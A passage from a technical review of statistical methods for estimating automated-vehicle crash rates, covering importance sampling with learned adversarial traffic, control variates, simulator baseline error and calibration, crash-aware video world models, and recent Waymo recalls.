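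A high value of a makes the expected crashes frequent and gives each a low weight, as with the cut-in in the NADE example. But it also raises the weight of any crash that happens in some other way, roughly doubling it if a is 0.5.

The reward balances these effects. The variance of the crash-rate estimate depends on the average of I(x)w(x)² over runs drawn from the network's own distribution. The training runs come from a different, fixed distribution, so each has to be reweighted, and the reward for a run becomes

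r(x) = −I(x) w(x) w_b(x),

where w is the importance weight under the network's current choices and w_b is the weight under the distribution that produced the training run. A run without a crash earns zero. A crash always earns a penalty, but the penalty is tiny if the network would have made that crash common. Maximising the average reward minimises the variance of the estimate. (Feng and colleagues also rescale the reward and clip it to between −100 and 100, so the match is not exact. This can make the trained network less efficient, but it can't bias the estimate.)

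During training, the principal vehicle makes its adversarial manoeuvre with a fixed probability of 0.01. If the network trained on its own behaviour instead, it could avoid penalties by making some crashes so rare that they never come up. In an experiment, a network trained this way produced more and more crashes and then underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues prove that the best training distribution is proportional to the square of the ideal sampling distribution divided by the network's current one, so training should concentrate on the crashes the network currently samples too rarely. The fixed value of 0.01 is a rough substitute for this distribution that worked in their experiments.

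### Results in simulation and on test tracks

Feng and colleagues ran the trained agents in simulation and then with a real car on two test tracks in Michigan. The table gives the number of runs needed to match the precision of the 2021 tests, a relative half-width of 0.3 at 90 percent confidence.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
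| Simulated two-lane highway, 4 km | 29 million | 13,000 | 2,200 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the 400-metre highway, the car crashed 0.158 times per million runs in natural traffic and in 0.32 percent of runs with the trained agents, about 20,000 times as often. If every crash had carried the same weight, 30 crashes, or about 9,400 runs, would have been enough. Because the weights were unequal, the test needed about ten times as many runs. The same agents, without retraining, sped up the test of a second simulated car about 1,000 times.

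The weighted crash rates agreed with those in natural traffic in total, by crash type and by severity. This is a limited check because, at that crash rate, the 234 million natural simulations Feng and colleagues ran contain only about 37 crashes. The total natural crash rate is therefore uncertain by about 27 percent either way at 90 percent confidence, and the rate of any one crash type is more uncertain.

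These speed-ups are within the range that NADE achieved in 2021 with a hand-set probability, though the cars and the time steps differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The learned version more clearly improves on NADE in scope, because it also handled a roundabout and a 25-kilometre trip, about the length of an average American commute.

In the track tests, Feng and colleagues drove a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility and on the streets of Mcity, a purpose-built urban track. All the other traffic was virtual, so the car could collide with another vehicle without anyone being hurt. A simulator received the car's position, moved the background vehicles in response and sent their positions back by radio, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The researchers also drew the virtual vehicles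 into the camera images, but the driving software took their positions from the radio messages, so the reported crash rates don't reflect perception errors.

The natural-traffic figures for the tracks imply crash rates of about 1.2 per million tests on the highway and 1.4 per million in the city. With a relative half-width of 0.3, the 90 percent intervals run from about 0.8 to 1.6 per million on the highway and from 1.0 to 1.9 in the city. The track results have no independent check like the one available in simulation, because nobody drove 25 million laps in natural traffic.

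The upper end of the advertised speed-up, 1,000 to 100,000 times, comes from these two track tests. In simulation, the method was about 2,000 times faster over the same 4 kilometres of highway. Even with that speed-up, the real car would have needed more than 10,000 laps, too many for an academic group, so Feng and colleagues replaced the traffic based on recorded driving with a simpler model. The simpler model used randomised versions of the two standard formulas for following another car and changing lanes. For the interval to be so narrow after 156 tests, at least 25 of them must have ended in a crash. The sampling distribution was evidently close to ideal for this traffic, probably because simple drivers create danger in a few predictable ways. The speed-up of 160,000 therefore applies to simplified traffic, and the simulated figure of about 2,000 is a better guide to how the method performs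 in realistic traffic.

### When the car fails somewhere else

The network trains against one car, and the criticality formula relies on a surrogate model, but the car under test may have weaknesses that neither of them has. Liu and colleagues now use a calibrated model of human driving as the surrogate. They also cite a study in which over 90 percent of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A surrogate that drives like a person will tend to rate the moments before such crashes as harmless.

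Suppose each run has one critical moment, when the principal vehicle can cut in sharply or merge slowly. Each manoeuvre has a natural probability of one in 100,000, and the car crashes one time in ten after either, so each contributes one crash per million runs. The surrogate sometimes crashes after sharp cut-ins but never after slow merges. The tester draws a share ε of the manoeuvres from natural behaviour and makes the vehicle cut in sharply in the rest.

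| Natural share ε | Runs for a 10% standard error if only cut-ins are dangerous | Runs if slow merges are dangerous too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (crude Monte Carlo) | 100 million | 50 million |
| 0.5 | 1,900 | 50 million |
| 0.1 | 1,010 | 250 million |
| 0.01 | 910 | 2.5 billion |
| 0.001 | 900 | 25 billion |

The estimate is unbiased in every row, but it can mislead as it did in the earlier example with two dangers. When ε is 0.1, a test of 1,010 runs has about a one in 10,000 chance of containing a crash after a slow merge, so nearly every such test gives an estimate of half the true rate.

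Reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.001 roughly halves the work if the surrogate is right and multiplies it by 500 if the surrogate is wrong. Training pushes ε in the risky direction, toward smaller values, because a network that trains against a car with only the first weakness receives no penalty for neglecting slow merges. Its reward is highest when ε is as small as possible. The limits on *a* keep ε at 0.001 or above, which keeps the estimate unbiased but allows a weight of 1,000 at a single moment.

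A tester can avoid the surrogate by training an adversary directly against the real software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) did this with a commercial planner in which crude Monte Carlo had found no failures. The adversary learned to cause collisions. However, every training run has to use the system under test, and limited computing power restricted how far the method could be tuned.

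### Using several surrogates and updating them

In the example, 1,010 runs are again enough with ε at 0.1 if the tester adds a second surrogate that does crash after slow merges and splits the adversarial share equally between the two manoeuvres. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to overtaking. Its simulation has a slow leading vehicle, a background vehicle and the car under test, and runs for up to 20 seconds in 0.1-second steps.

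When the sampling distribution was built from a surrogate that drives more cautiously than the car, the estimate failed to converge to the crash rate in natural traffic. A blend of three surrogates with normal, aggressive and conservative styles gave the right rate for all three cars tested.

Blending the surrogates equally wastes runs on those that don't resemble the car. So Yang and colleagues used preliminary tests to learn how often the car crashes after particular manoeuvres, concentrating on the manoeuvres where the surrogates' predictions were furthest off. They then chose the blend whose predictions best fitted the results. The table shows how many runs are needed for a relative half-width of 0.3.

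| Car under test | Natural traffic | Equal blend | Fitted blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard car-following formula | 123 million | 4.46 million | 2.78 million |
| Same formula, calibrated to other data | 70 million | 1.94 million | 1.52 million |
| Neural network trained by reinforcement learning | 157 million | 5.74 million | 3.67 million |

Fitting the blend took between 35,000 and 49,000 tests and saved 22 to 38 percent of the runs that followed, so it was worth doing. The first car was identical to one of the surrogates, and the method gave that surrogate 95 percent of the blend. But the total speed-up over natural traffic was only about 45 times. The method can only change how much testing goes to each danger that at least one surrogate already has. Its convergence proof assumes that the surrogates together cover every critical state of the car. For a black-box car, the tester can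 make this more likely by choosing varied surrogates but can't check it.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* and change the surrogate itself during testing. A neural network predicts from the start of a scenario whether the system will fail. The tester draws a fixed share of scenarios at random and keeps redrawing the rest until the network predicts a failure. If tests are plentiful, the tester retrains the network on the results after every 5,000 tests. If tests are scarce, the method keeps several networks and mainly adjusts how much each contributes to a blend, which needs far less data.

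They tested this in simulation on a predator-and-prey game, a navigation task and a two-legged walking robot. They measured *average precision*, which is close to 1 when a network ranks real failures above everything else. After 150,000 tests, retraining had raised it from 0.08 to 0.16 in the game, from 0.12 to 0.59 in navigation and from 0.18 to 0.27 for the walker. After only 10,000 tests, the blend did better than retraining in all three (0.15 against 0.10, 0.54 against 0.21, and 0.22 against 0.21). However, one of the blend's three networks had learned from the system under test, an advantage a real tester would lack.

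The game also shows that an adaptive method can end up recognising fewer of the failures. When Yang and colleagues drew no scenarios at random, the share of predicted failures that were real rose from 6 to 35 percent, but the share of all failures that the network recognised fell from 56 to 10 percent. With half drawn at random, it still recognised 42 percent. These experiments measured how well the method predicts and finds failures. They did not estimate a failure rate, and none involved a car.

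### Correcting the estimate after the runs

*Control variates* reduce the variance without changing which scenarios the tester runs. In the example with two surrogates and ε at 0.1, the tester expects about 450 sharp cut-ins in 1,000 runs. If 480 occur by chance, the estimate will probably include too many of the resulting crashes. Because the tester knows the expected number exactly, they can use the excess to correct the estimate.

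In general, let q be the blended sampling distribution and qⱼ the distribution built from surrogate j. The ratio qⱼ(x)/q(x) averages exactly 1 over runs drawn from q, so subtracting multiples of its deviation from 1 leaves the expected estimate unchanged:

p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ) − Σⱼ βⱼ (qⱼ(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) − 1) ].

A linear regression of the weighted results on these deviations gives the coefficients βⱼ. With the best coefficients, the variance is no higher than if the tester had used only the runs from the best surrogate, so a bad surrogate does no harm beyond wasting its share of the runs.

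Correcting for the choice of surrogate is difficult because the choice repeats at every time step. With ten surrogates and ten seconds of driving at ten steps per second, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, reduced the number by considering only the critical moments. They grouped the runs by how many critical moments each contained and fitted a separate regression in each group.

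In overtaking tests, they reported that this cut the number of runs needed to reach a relative half-width of 0.3 from 8.7 million to 1.3 million for a car identical to one of the surrogates. Across twelve versions of the car with different settings, it cut the number of runs tenfold on average. The gain was smallest for the identical car because a car that matches the surrogates less closely leaves more variance to remove.

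The printed algorithm centres each control variate on its sample average, which is a problem because the correction depends on the difference between that average and the known one. A regression centred this way returns the ordinary NADE estimate unchanged, but the algorithm computes the half-width from the smaller variation left after it. If the experiments followed the printed steps, the tenfold gain made the reported intervals about three times narrower without making the estimates more accurate. Repeating the whole test many times and measuring how much the estimates scatter could show whether accuracy improved.

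Even a correct control variate can't help if none of the runs contains a crash after a slow merge.

### Does learning from the test runs bias the estimate?

Using the same runs to adapt the sampling distribution and to estimate the crash rate does not in itself cause bias. Owen and Zhou (2019), in *The square root rule for adaptive importance sampling*, consider a test in several rounds, where earlier results determine the next round's sampling distribution. Given the earlier rounds, each round's estimate still equals the true value on average, as long as the tester computes the weights from the distribution actually used in that round and the support condition holds. The errors are uncorrelated across rounds even though earlier rounds influence later ones.

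Combining the rounds can bias the estimate. The textbook method gives each round a share inversely proportional to its variance, but the tester has to estimate that variance from the same few crashes. A round that happens to contain a heavily weighted crash has a high estimate and a high measured variance, so it receives a small share, and the combined estimate comes out too low. A round with no crashes would appear to have no variance.

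In the slow-merge example, with one surrogate, ε at 0.1 and rounds of 1,000 runs, an ordinary round gives an estimate of about one crash per million, with a standard error of 10 percent of that estimate. A round with a slow-merge crash gives an estimate of about 1 percent, with a standard error as large as the estimate. Its weight in the combined estimate is then about one ten-billionth of an ordinary round's. The combined estimate therefore stays near one per million however many rounds the tester runs, although the true rate is two per million.

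The remedy is to fix the shares before seeing any results. Owen and Zhou recommend making the share of round k proportional to √k, so that later rounds, which usually have better sampling distributions, count for more. With four rounds, the shares are about 16, 23, 28 and 33 percent. They prove that if the variance of round k is proportional to k^(−y), with y anywhere between 0 and 1, the combined variance is at most 12.5 percent higher than with the best possible shares.

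A tester can also keep the data used to choose the blend separate from the data used for the estimate. Yang and colleagues did this in the 2024 overtaking tests by choosing the blend before running the tests for the estimate. Control variates are a partial exception, because the regression fits its coefficients to the same runs it corrects. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces a bias but describe it as usually negligible. Fitting the coefficients on one half of the runs and applying them to the other half would remove the bias, provided the tester centres the control variates on their known averages.

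## How far can the simulated traffic be trusted to match real roads?

An unbiased estimate is right on average, but only for the traffic in the simulator. Let p̂ be the estimate, p_sim the crash probability under the simulated baseline distribution, and p_road the probability on real roads. The total error splits into two parts:

p̂ − p_road = (p̂ − p_sim) + (p_sim − p_road).

The estimate's error combines sampling error, which shrinks as the tester adds runs, with *baseline error*, which does not depend on the number of runs. For an unbiased estimate from n runs, the mean squared error is σ²/n plus the square of the baseline error, where σ² is the variance of one run's contribution.

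In the earlier example, danger follows an exponential distribution and the car crashes when it exceeds 13.8. A tester who assumes a rate parameter of 1 finds a crash probability of about one in a million. If the parameter on real roads is 0.9, the true probability is e^(−0.9 × 13.8), or about 4 in a million. Increasing the number of runs from 1,850 to 185,000 narrows the tester's 95 percent interval from about 20 percent either side of the estimate to about 2 percent, but the estimate is still about a quarter of the true value.

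The 10 percent error in the parameter has such a large effect because it compounds up to the threshold. For a safer car that crashes only above 20.7, or about once in a billion runs, the same error changes the estimated crash rate by a factor of 8. Baseline error therefore tends to matter more as cars get safer.

If danger is exponentially distributed, ordinary traffic is enough to estimate the distribution's parameter. About 19,000 recorded scenarios give the crash probability with a standard error of 10 percent, even if none of them is a crash. But ordinary traffic provides little evidence about whether the distribution stays exponential at the high levels of danger where crashes happen. Suppose one scenario in 10,000 involves an inattentive driver, for whom danger averages 3 instead of 1. About 1 percent of those scenarios end in a crash, which adds one crash per million scenarios and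 doubles the total. The 19,000 recordings would contain about two scenarios with an inattentive driver, and probably neither would look unusual.

### From manoeuvre tables to learned drivers

The 2021 NADE tests used tables of how often recorded drivers chose each manoeuvre in each situation. These tables are easy to inspect but have gaps. If 1,000 recordings of a situation contain no sharp cut-in, the table lists its probability as zero, although by the zero-event rule the true probability could be as high as 3 in 1,000. Importance sampling can't correct this, because a manoeuvre with zero baseline probability gets zero weight however often the tester produces it. Broader categories of situation leave fewer gaps, but they mix situations in which people drive differently.

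*Imitation learning* replaces the table with a neural network trained to predict what a recorded driver will do next. The network can handle situations that fall between the recorded ones, but small errors accumulate. When a simulated car drifts slightly out of position, the network has fewer examples to imitate, so the next error is larger.

A simulator must also be very precise to reproduce how rarely real drivers crash. Suppose a network makes 2.5 decisions per second and one decision in 100,000 causes a crash. At 25 miles per hour, each simulated driver would crash about every 280 miles, more than a thousand times as often as a human driver. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier learned simulators had crash rates well above those of real traffic and could run for only a few seconds.

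### How NeuralNDE gets its crash rate

Yan and colleagues built NeuralNDE to fix both problems. Its main component is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The Transformer treats each vehicle as a token, the way a language model treats a piece of text, so its prediction for one vehicle can depend on all the others. It handles up to 32 vehicles at once.

The model takes each vehicle's position and heading at five moments, 0.4 seconds apart. It predicts a mean and a variance for each vehicle's position at the next five moments, along with a single heading. The simulator draws the vehicles' movements from these distributions, advances by 0.4 seconds and repeats. Yan and colleagues also used adversarial training, as O'Kelly and colleagues did for their background drivers, to discourage unrealistic behaviour such as leaving the road.

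The initial model was accurate for ordinary driving but produced far too many crashes. Yan and colleagues added two components that act when the model predicts a collision in the next step. A *conflict critic* accepts the collision with a probability that depends on the type of collision. If it rejects the collision, a *safety mapping network* changes the vehicles' movements to avoid it. They trained this network to imitate a simple physical rule, in which two vehicles about to collide repel each other along the directions they are facing. The correction reduced the error in the crash rate by several orders of magnitude.

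The recordings came from roadside sensors at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor that has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Police reports from 2016 to 2020 supplied the crash types and severities. In about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. The mix of crash types also matched.

Both of these matches follow from the way Yan and colleagues set the acceptance probabilities. They started with one probability a for all crash types, ran the simulator and updated the probability:

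new a = old a × (real crash rate ÷ simulated crash rate).

If accepting 10 percent of predicted collisions produces five times as many crashes as on real roads, the next attempt accepts 2 percent. The researchers repeated this until the simulated and real crash rates agreed, then adjusted the acceptance probability for each crash type separately. If sideswipes make up 20 percent of simulated crashes and 40 percent of real ones, their acceptance probability doubles. The 3 percent difference in the final crash rate mostly reflects when the researchers stopped adjusting.

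NeuralNDE also reproduced measures that Yan and colleagues did not adjust, which is better evidence of realism. These include the severity of crashes, the distances between vehicles in near misses, and the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it. The simulated near misses could easily have been unrealistic, because many of them must be collisions that the safety mapping network prevented at the last moment. But these comparisons use the same roundabout that supplied the training data. When Yan and colleagues extended the method to a small road network, they compared it with traffic from another simulator, so that test shows only that NeuralNDE can copy simulated traffic on a larger scale.

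People may drive differently around an automated car. Recordings of human traffic don't contain these reactions, so even a simulation that perfectly reproduces the recorded roundabout traffic could be inaccurate once the automated car being tested enters it.

### TeraSim's match with Michigan crash records

The extension of NADE to city streets uses a simpler baseline. Liu and colleagues simulated traffic at the Mcity test track with standard formulas for following other cars and changing lanes. They took the car-following settings from two earlier studies of recorded driving and kept the simulator's default settings for changing lanes. Simulated drivers who obey these formulas don't crash, so the baseline also includes the lapses of attention mentioned earlier, in which a driver can overlook another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign.

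The simulated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. This 2.3 percent difference is not independent confirmation that the traffic is realistic, although Liu and colleagues say that the result confirms the simulation's fidelity. Their methods section explains that they used the same Michigan records to set the probabilities of human error, so that the crash rate, the types of crash and their locations would agree. According to *TeraSim*, testers can likewise adjust the probabilities of dangerous events until the accident rate matches real data.

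The choice of target is also debatable. Mcity is a closed track with no ordinary crash rate, so Liu and colleagues used the figure for all of Michigan. If Mcity carried public traffic, it would probably have more crashes per mile than the state, because it is a short course with six signalised intersections and three roundabouts. The Ann Arbor roundabout has about 195 crashes per million miles. *TeraSim* uses 1.86 per million miles for human drivers, and a simulator fitted to 3.00 would be 60 percent too high by that standard.

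Calibration is still worth doing, because it removes a known error in the overall level of danger. But a simulation that gives the right crash rate for human drivers can still give the wrong one for an automated car. If human drivers have 3 crashes per million miles from two causes, and an automated car avoids 99 percent of the crashes from cause A and 50 percent of those from cause B, the automated car's crash rate depends on how many of the 3 crashes come from each cause.

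| | Human crashes from A | Human crashes from B | Human total | Automated car's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.18 |
| Real roads | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.77 |

The simulator's crash rate is exactly right for human drivers but more than four times too low for the automated car. Comparing the types of crashes in simulation and on real roads would reveal this error only if the two causes led to different types. A driver looking away and a driver misjudging a gap, for example, could both cause the same rear-end collision.

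A stronger test would keep some data out of the calibration, for example by fitting the error probabilities to one city and predicting the crash rate in another. Liu and colleagues had no real data for checking the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights. They also gave the driving software the exact positions of other vehicles. They name realistic sensor data and long-term human behaviour as the main remaining gaps.

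### Video models that leave out the collision

World models that generate video could fill the gap in sensor data, but most learn from recordings that rarely include a collision. Collisions are rare on the road, and the drivers who collect the data usually brake or swerve in time, so dangerous moments in the training data nearly always end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a November preprint from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, calls this *survivorship bias* and measures its effect.

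The researchers compared two published world models, Vista and GEM, with a new one they had trained on a roughly equal mix of accident footage and routine driving. They tested the models on 100 dashcam recordings in which the car carrying the camera was about to crash. They gave each model a single frame and the path the car actually took, but not the movements of other road users. They started the prediction about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact and checked by eye whether the generated video contained a collision. To test for false alarms, they used 50 clips of safe driving from the same dashcam collection.

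| Model | Collisions generated 0.5 s before a real one | Collisions generated from safe dashcam clips |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% |
| Model trained with accident footage | 86% | 8% |

The videos from the two published models left out the crash in several ways. In one example, a van about to hit the car vanished. Most often, the generated car left the path the researchers had specified, for instance by stopping. Leaving the path is a serious fault in a testing simulator, because the video then shows the consequences of an action the tested system did not take.

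Part of the gap may have other causes. The new model had trained on footage from the same collection (though not on the test clips), and its training gave extra weight to the parts of the image containing other road users. A single frame also doesn't show how fast those road users are moving, so some misses were reasonable. But a separate test, using a research van whose footage neither model had trained on, suggests that familiar footage doesn't explain the whole gap. When a pedestrian dummy began to cross in front of the van, the researchers used each model's predictions to choose between braking and driving on. The new model's predictions led to braking in all 30 decisions, and Vista's did in 30 percent.

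Training on accident footage made the predictions more responsive to danger, but they still can't serve as a baseline for a crash rate. About 40 percent of the distinct training clips contained a crash, a mixture the researchers chose to teach the model what collisions look like. On 100 routine clips from another dataset, no model generated a collision more than 1 percent of the time. But if a clip covers three seconds at 25 miles per hour, a 1 percent rate would mean a crash every two miles, which is far too high for a baseline. Even if a model generated no collisions in 100 clips, that would show only that its rate is below 3 percent.

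By the same arithmetic, a survivorship-biased model doesn't necessarily underestimate the crash rate. Vista removed most of the real collisions but also added one to a safe clip. Real collisions are so rare in ordinary traffic that a model could add more spurious ones than the real ones it removes, even if it adds them at a tiny rate.

### Choosing test cases from recorded driving

A tester can avoid modelling traffic by taking scenarios from recordings. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes its scenarios from SHRP2, a large study that recorded everyday driving at six American sites. The pool contained 55,920 ordinary segments and 90 crashes, each 15 seconds long and described by 48 numbers such as speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest vehicle.

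They selected 118 cases to differ widely from one another, so that the set would include unusual situations, and to resemble the whole pool when weighted. A neural network helped choose the cases and assigned the weights. The selection included all six of the pool's most extreme cases, those beyond the 99.99th percentile. A car's estimated crash rate is the weighted number of cases it fails divided by the weighted distance, with corrections for how the pool was assembled. Dividing this rate by the human rate in SHRP2, about 2.7 crashes per million miles, gives the car's risk relative to human drivers.

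As a check, Qian and colleagues scored the SHRP2 drivers themselves, who should score 1. They got 1.18, with a 95 percent interval from 0.44 to 3.14. That is consistent with 1, but the interval is so wide that an estimate twice as high as it should be would also have passed.

The score depends heavily on which cases a car fails. In two hypothetical examples with five failures each, one car was rated 13.9 times as risky as a human driver and the other one ten-thousandth as risky. The stated intervals are hard to rely on because the formula sets the chance of failure at 25 percent for any case the car passed and 75 percent for any case it failed. Their width therefore depends mostly on how unequal the weights are. For a car that almost never fails, the method depends on the assumption that passing one case means passing all the recorded situations that resemble it in the 48 numbers used to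 compare them.

Using recordings does not remove the baseline error either, because the recordings are selected. Qian and colleagues started with about 300,000 ordinary segments and kept fewer than a fifth, dropping those with missing radar data, low average speeds or no other vehicle within 60 metres. They also left out single-vehicle crashes, reasoning that the radar has nothing to measure in them and that most result from human errors, such as distraction, which automated systems avoid.

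### Floods and road works

An automated vehicle can get into trouble with no other vehicle nearby, as a Waymo car did in April 2026. The car, which had no passengers, came to a flooded section of a 40-mile-per-hour road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). While Waymo developed a permanent remedy, it kept the cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

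A second recall, covering 3,871 vehicles, concerned freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix once on April 11 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to the filing, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated the software in June.

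The update evidently did not end the problem. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports a new recall in November after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* adds that California had barred the cars from its freeways a few days earlier, and that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. (It also cites a figure of 3,871 vehicles, which may come from the summer recall.)

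A crash-rate estimate covers only the hazards in the simulated baseline. If the simulator has no standing water, p_sim is the crash rate on roads without it, however well the tester chooses the sampling distribution. Even a very rare hazard can add substantially to a safe car's crash rate. Suppose a car meets a hazard once in 10 million miles and has a serious crash in one of every ten encounters. The hazard then adds 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, which equals Waymo's entire recorded rate.

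TeraSim can already create lane closures and change the weather, but a tester also needs to know how often each kind of closure or flood occurs. A test that gives the driving software the location of everything around it cannot reveal a failure to recognise a construction zone. Human crash records are also a poor guide to such failures, because an attentive person rarely drives between cones into a closed lane.

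These events also weaken the assumption that miles are independent. Seven cars made similar mistakes on one day because they shared the same software and probably met the same road works. Thirteen such entries contain less information than 13 unrelated ones, so treating them as independent understates the uncertainty in the rate. Waymo's interim remedies also change where and when the cars drive, which changes the baseline distribution.

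### Can anyone put a limit on the baseline error?

Showing that two distributions are close is not enough to limit the difference between their crash rates. Yan and colleagues measure closeness with the *Hellinger distance*, H, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If H is the distance between the full distributions of simulated and real scenarios, the crash probabilities satisfy

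√p_road ≤ √p_sim + √2 H.

If the simulated crash probability is one in a million and the Hellinger distance H between the simulated and real scenario distributions is 0.01, the real crash probability could be as high as 230 in a million, even though the two distributions would seem to agree very closely on a graph. To guarantee that the real probability is at most twice the simulated one, H must be below 0.0003. Measuring the real distribution that precisely would take about 28 million recorded scenarios, even if scenarios fell into only 20 categories. At one crash per million scenarios, those recordings would contain about 28 crashes, so the tester could estimate the crash rate by counting them, without a simulation.

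Narrower limits need assumptions about how the simulator might be wrong. A tester who names a set of plausible baselines can compute the crash rate under each one from the same runs by changing the numerator of the importance weights. In the exponential example, the 1,850 runs that gave one in a million for a rate parameter of 1 also give 4 in a million for 0.9, with a standard error of about 10 percent. If the parameter could lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, the crash probability lies between 0.26 and 4 in a million. This range represents the uncertainty far better than the original interval of 20 percent either way. It holds only if real traffic is somewhere in the chosen set, and reweighting can't account for events, such as floods, that never occurred in the runs.

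Road data can give a rough idea of how much the simulator leaves out. The *Good–Turing estimate*, a standard statistical formula, predicts how often a fleet will meet new kinds of hazard from the number of kinds it has met exactly once. If five kinds have each appeared once in 50 million miles, the fleet should expect to meet new kinds about 0.1 times per million miles. Even if every one of these encounters caused a crash, they would add about 0.1 crashes per million miles. The formula assumes that encounters are independent and that roads don't change. Its ceiling of 0.1 is also loose for serious crashes, at ten times Waymo's recorded rate.

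The most direct check is to simulate a car that has already driven many miles and compare its simulated crash rate with its real one. Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes establish its real injury-crash rate to within about 15 percent. A simulator that was not fitted to that rate can be tested against it, provided the simulation covers the same cities, roads and software releases. The same test would not work for serious-injury crashes, which are so few that a simulated rate could be several times too high or too low and still agree with Waymo's record.

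## How are generative models steered toward danger, and do the results stay realistic?

Recorded driving contains almost no crashes, so a tester who wants a particular dangerous situation has to steer a traffic model trained on it. NADE does this by choosing among manoeuvres whose natural probabilities the tester has specified. The newer methods use a neural network to alter whole paths, usually without computing how probable the result would be in ordinary traffic. They produce crashes quickly, but it is harder to tell whether the simulated drivers still behave like people.

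### Searching a traffic model for a crash

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE, an early method of this kind. Its traffic model is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that describes each vehicle's possible future by a short list of *latent* numbers, which a part of the network called the decoder turns into a path. The driving becomes less ordinary as the numbers become less typical, but even very unusual numbers give a path that a car could follow, because the decoder passes its output through a simple physical model of a steered vehicle.

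The search starts from eight seconds of real traffic. It leaves the first two seconds unchanged and adjusts the latent numbers of all the background agents for the other six. After each adjustment, it runs the planner (the part of the driving software that decides where to go) in the altered traffic and measures how close the other vehicles came. The planner is a black box, so the search follows gradients through a stand-in for it, which is part of the traffic model and is fitted to the path the planner actually took.

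In STRIVE, three penalties constrain the search by discouraging unlikely latent numbers, large departures from the original scene and collisions that don't involve the planner. Rempe and colleagues reduced the first two almost to zero for the vehicle most likely to hit the planner's car, because their training data contained no collisions and a strong plausibility penalty made it hard to produce any. The penalty therefore keeps the other vehicles realistic but barely constrains the driver whose behaviour matters most.

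With a simple rule-based planner, the search raised the share of scenarios ending in a collision from 1.2 to 27.4 percent. In 86.8 percent of these collision scenarios, a second search found a path that would have avoided the collision.

The traffic model made the crashes more realistic. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a search that directly adjusted one chosen vehicle's acceleration and steering, without the traffic model. In scenarios where both methods caused a crash, the attacking vehicle's average acceleration was 0.98 m/s² with STRIVE and 2.00 m/s² with the direct search. The attacking vehicle still left the drivable area in 10.8 percent of cases with STRIVE, compared with 16.5 percent with the direct search. *Learning from Risk* (2025) builds on the same kind of latent search and adds guidance from a language model.

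### One guided step of a diffusion model

Many recent generators are diffusion models. In training, the designers gradually add random noise to recorded paths until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to reverse the process. To generate a new path, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, often around 100. *Guidance* changes these steps to make a chosen property, such as a near collision, more likely.

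Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation*, guide each step like this:

1. The network takes the partly noisy path and predicts the clean path it will become.
2. From that prediction, the sampler computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the next, slightly less noisy path.
3. A cost function J scores the predicted clean path, with lower values for more dangerous ones. Its gradient g points in the direction in which the cost rises fastest.
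4. The sampler moves the mean the opposite way, to μ − σ²g, and draws the next path from a normal distribution around the new mean.

The cost applies to the predicted clean path because the distance between two cars means little while their positions are mostly noise.

Suppose we represent the path by a single number, the smallest gap between a background agent and the system under test. We measure the gap between the centres of the cars and count anything below 2 metres as a collision. At one late step, the model's mean is 8 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the cost is s times the gap, its gradient is s, and guidance lowers the mean by s metres.

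| Guidance strength s | New mean gap | Chance of a collision | Likelihood of the new mean under the unguided step, relative to 8 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 m | 1 in a billion | 1 |
| 2 | 6 m | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 7 |
| 4 | 4 m | 2.3% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 6 | 2 m | 50% | 1 in 66 million |

The shift grows in proportion to s, but the likelihood falls as e^(−s²/2), so each extra metre reduces the likelihood by a larger factor than the last. In a real generator, the next step partly undoes the shift because the network moves the path back toward ordinary driving. Stronger guidance overrides more of that correction.

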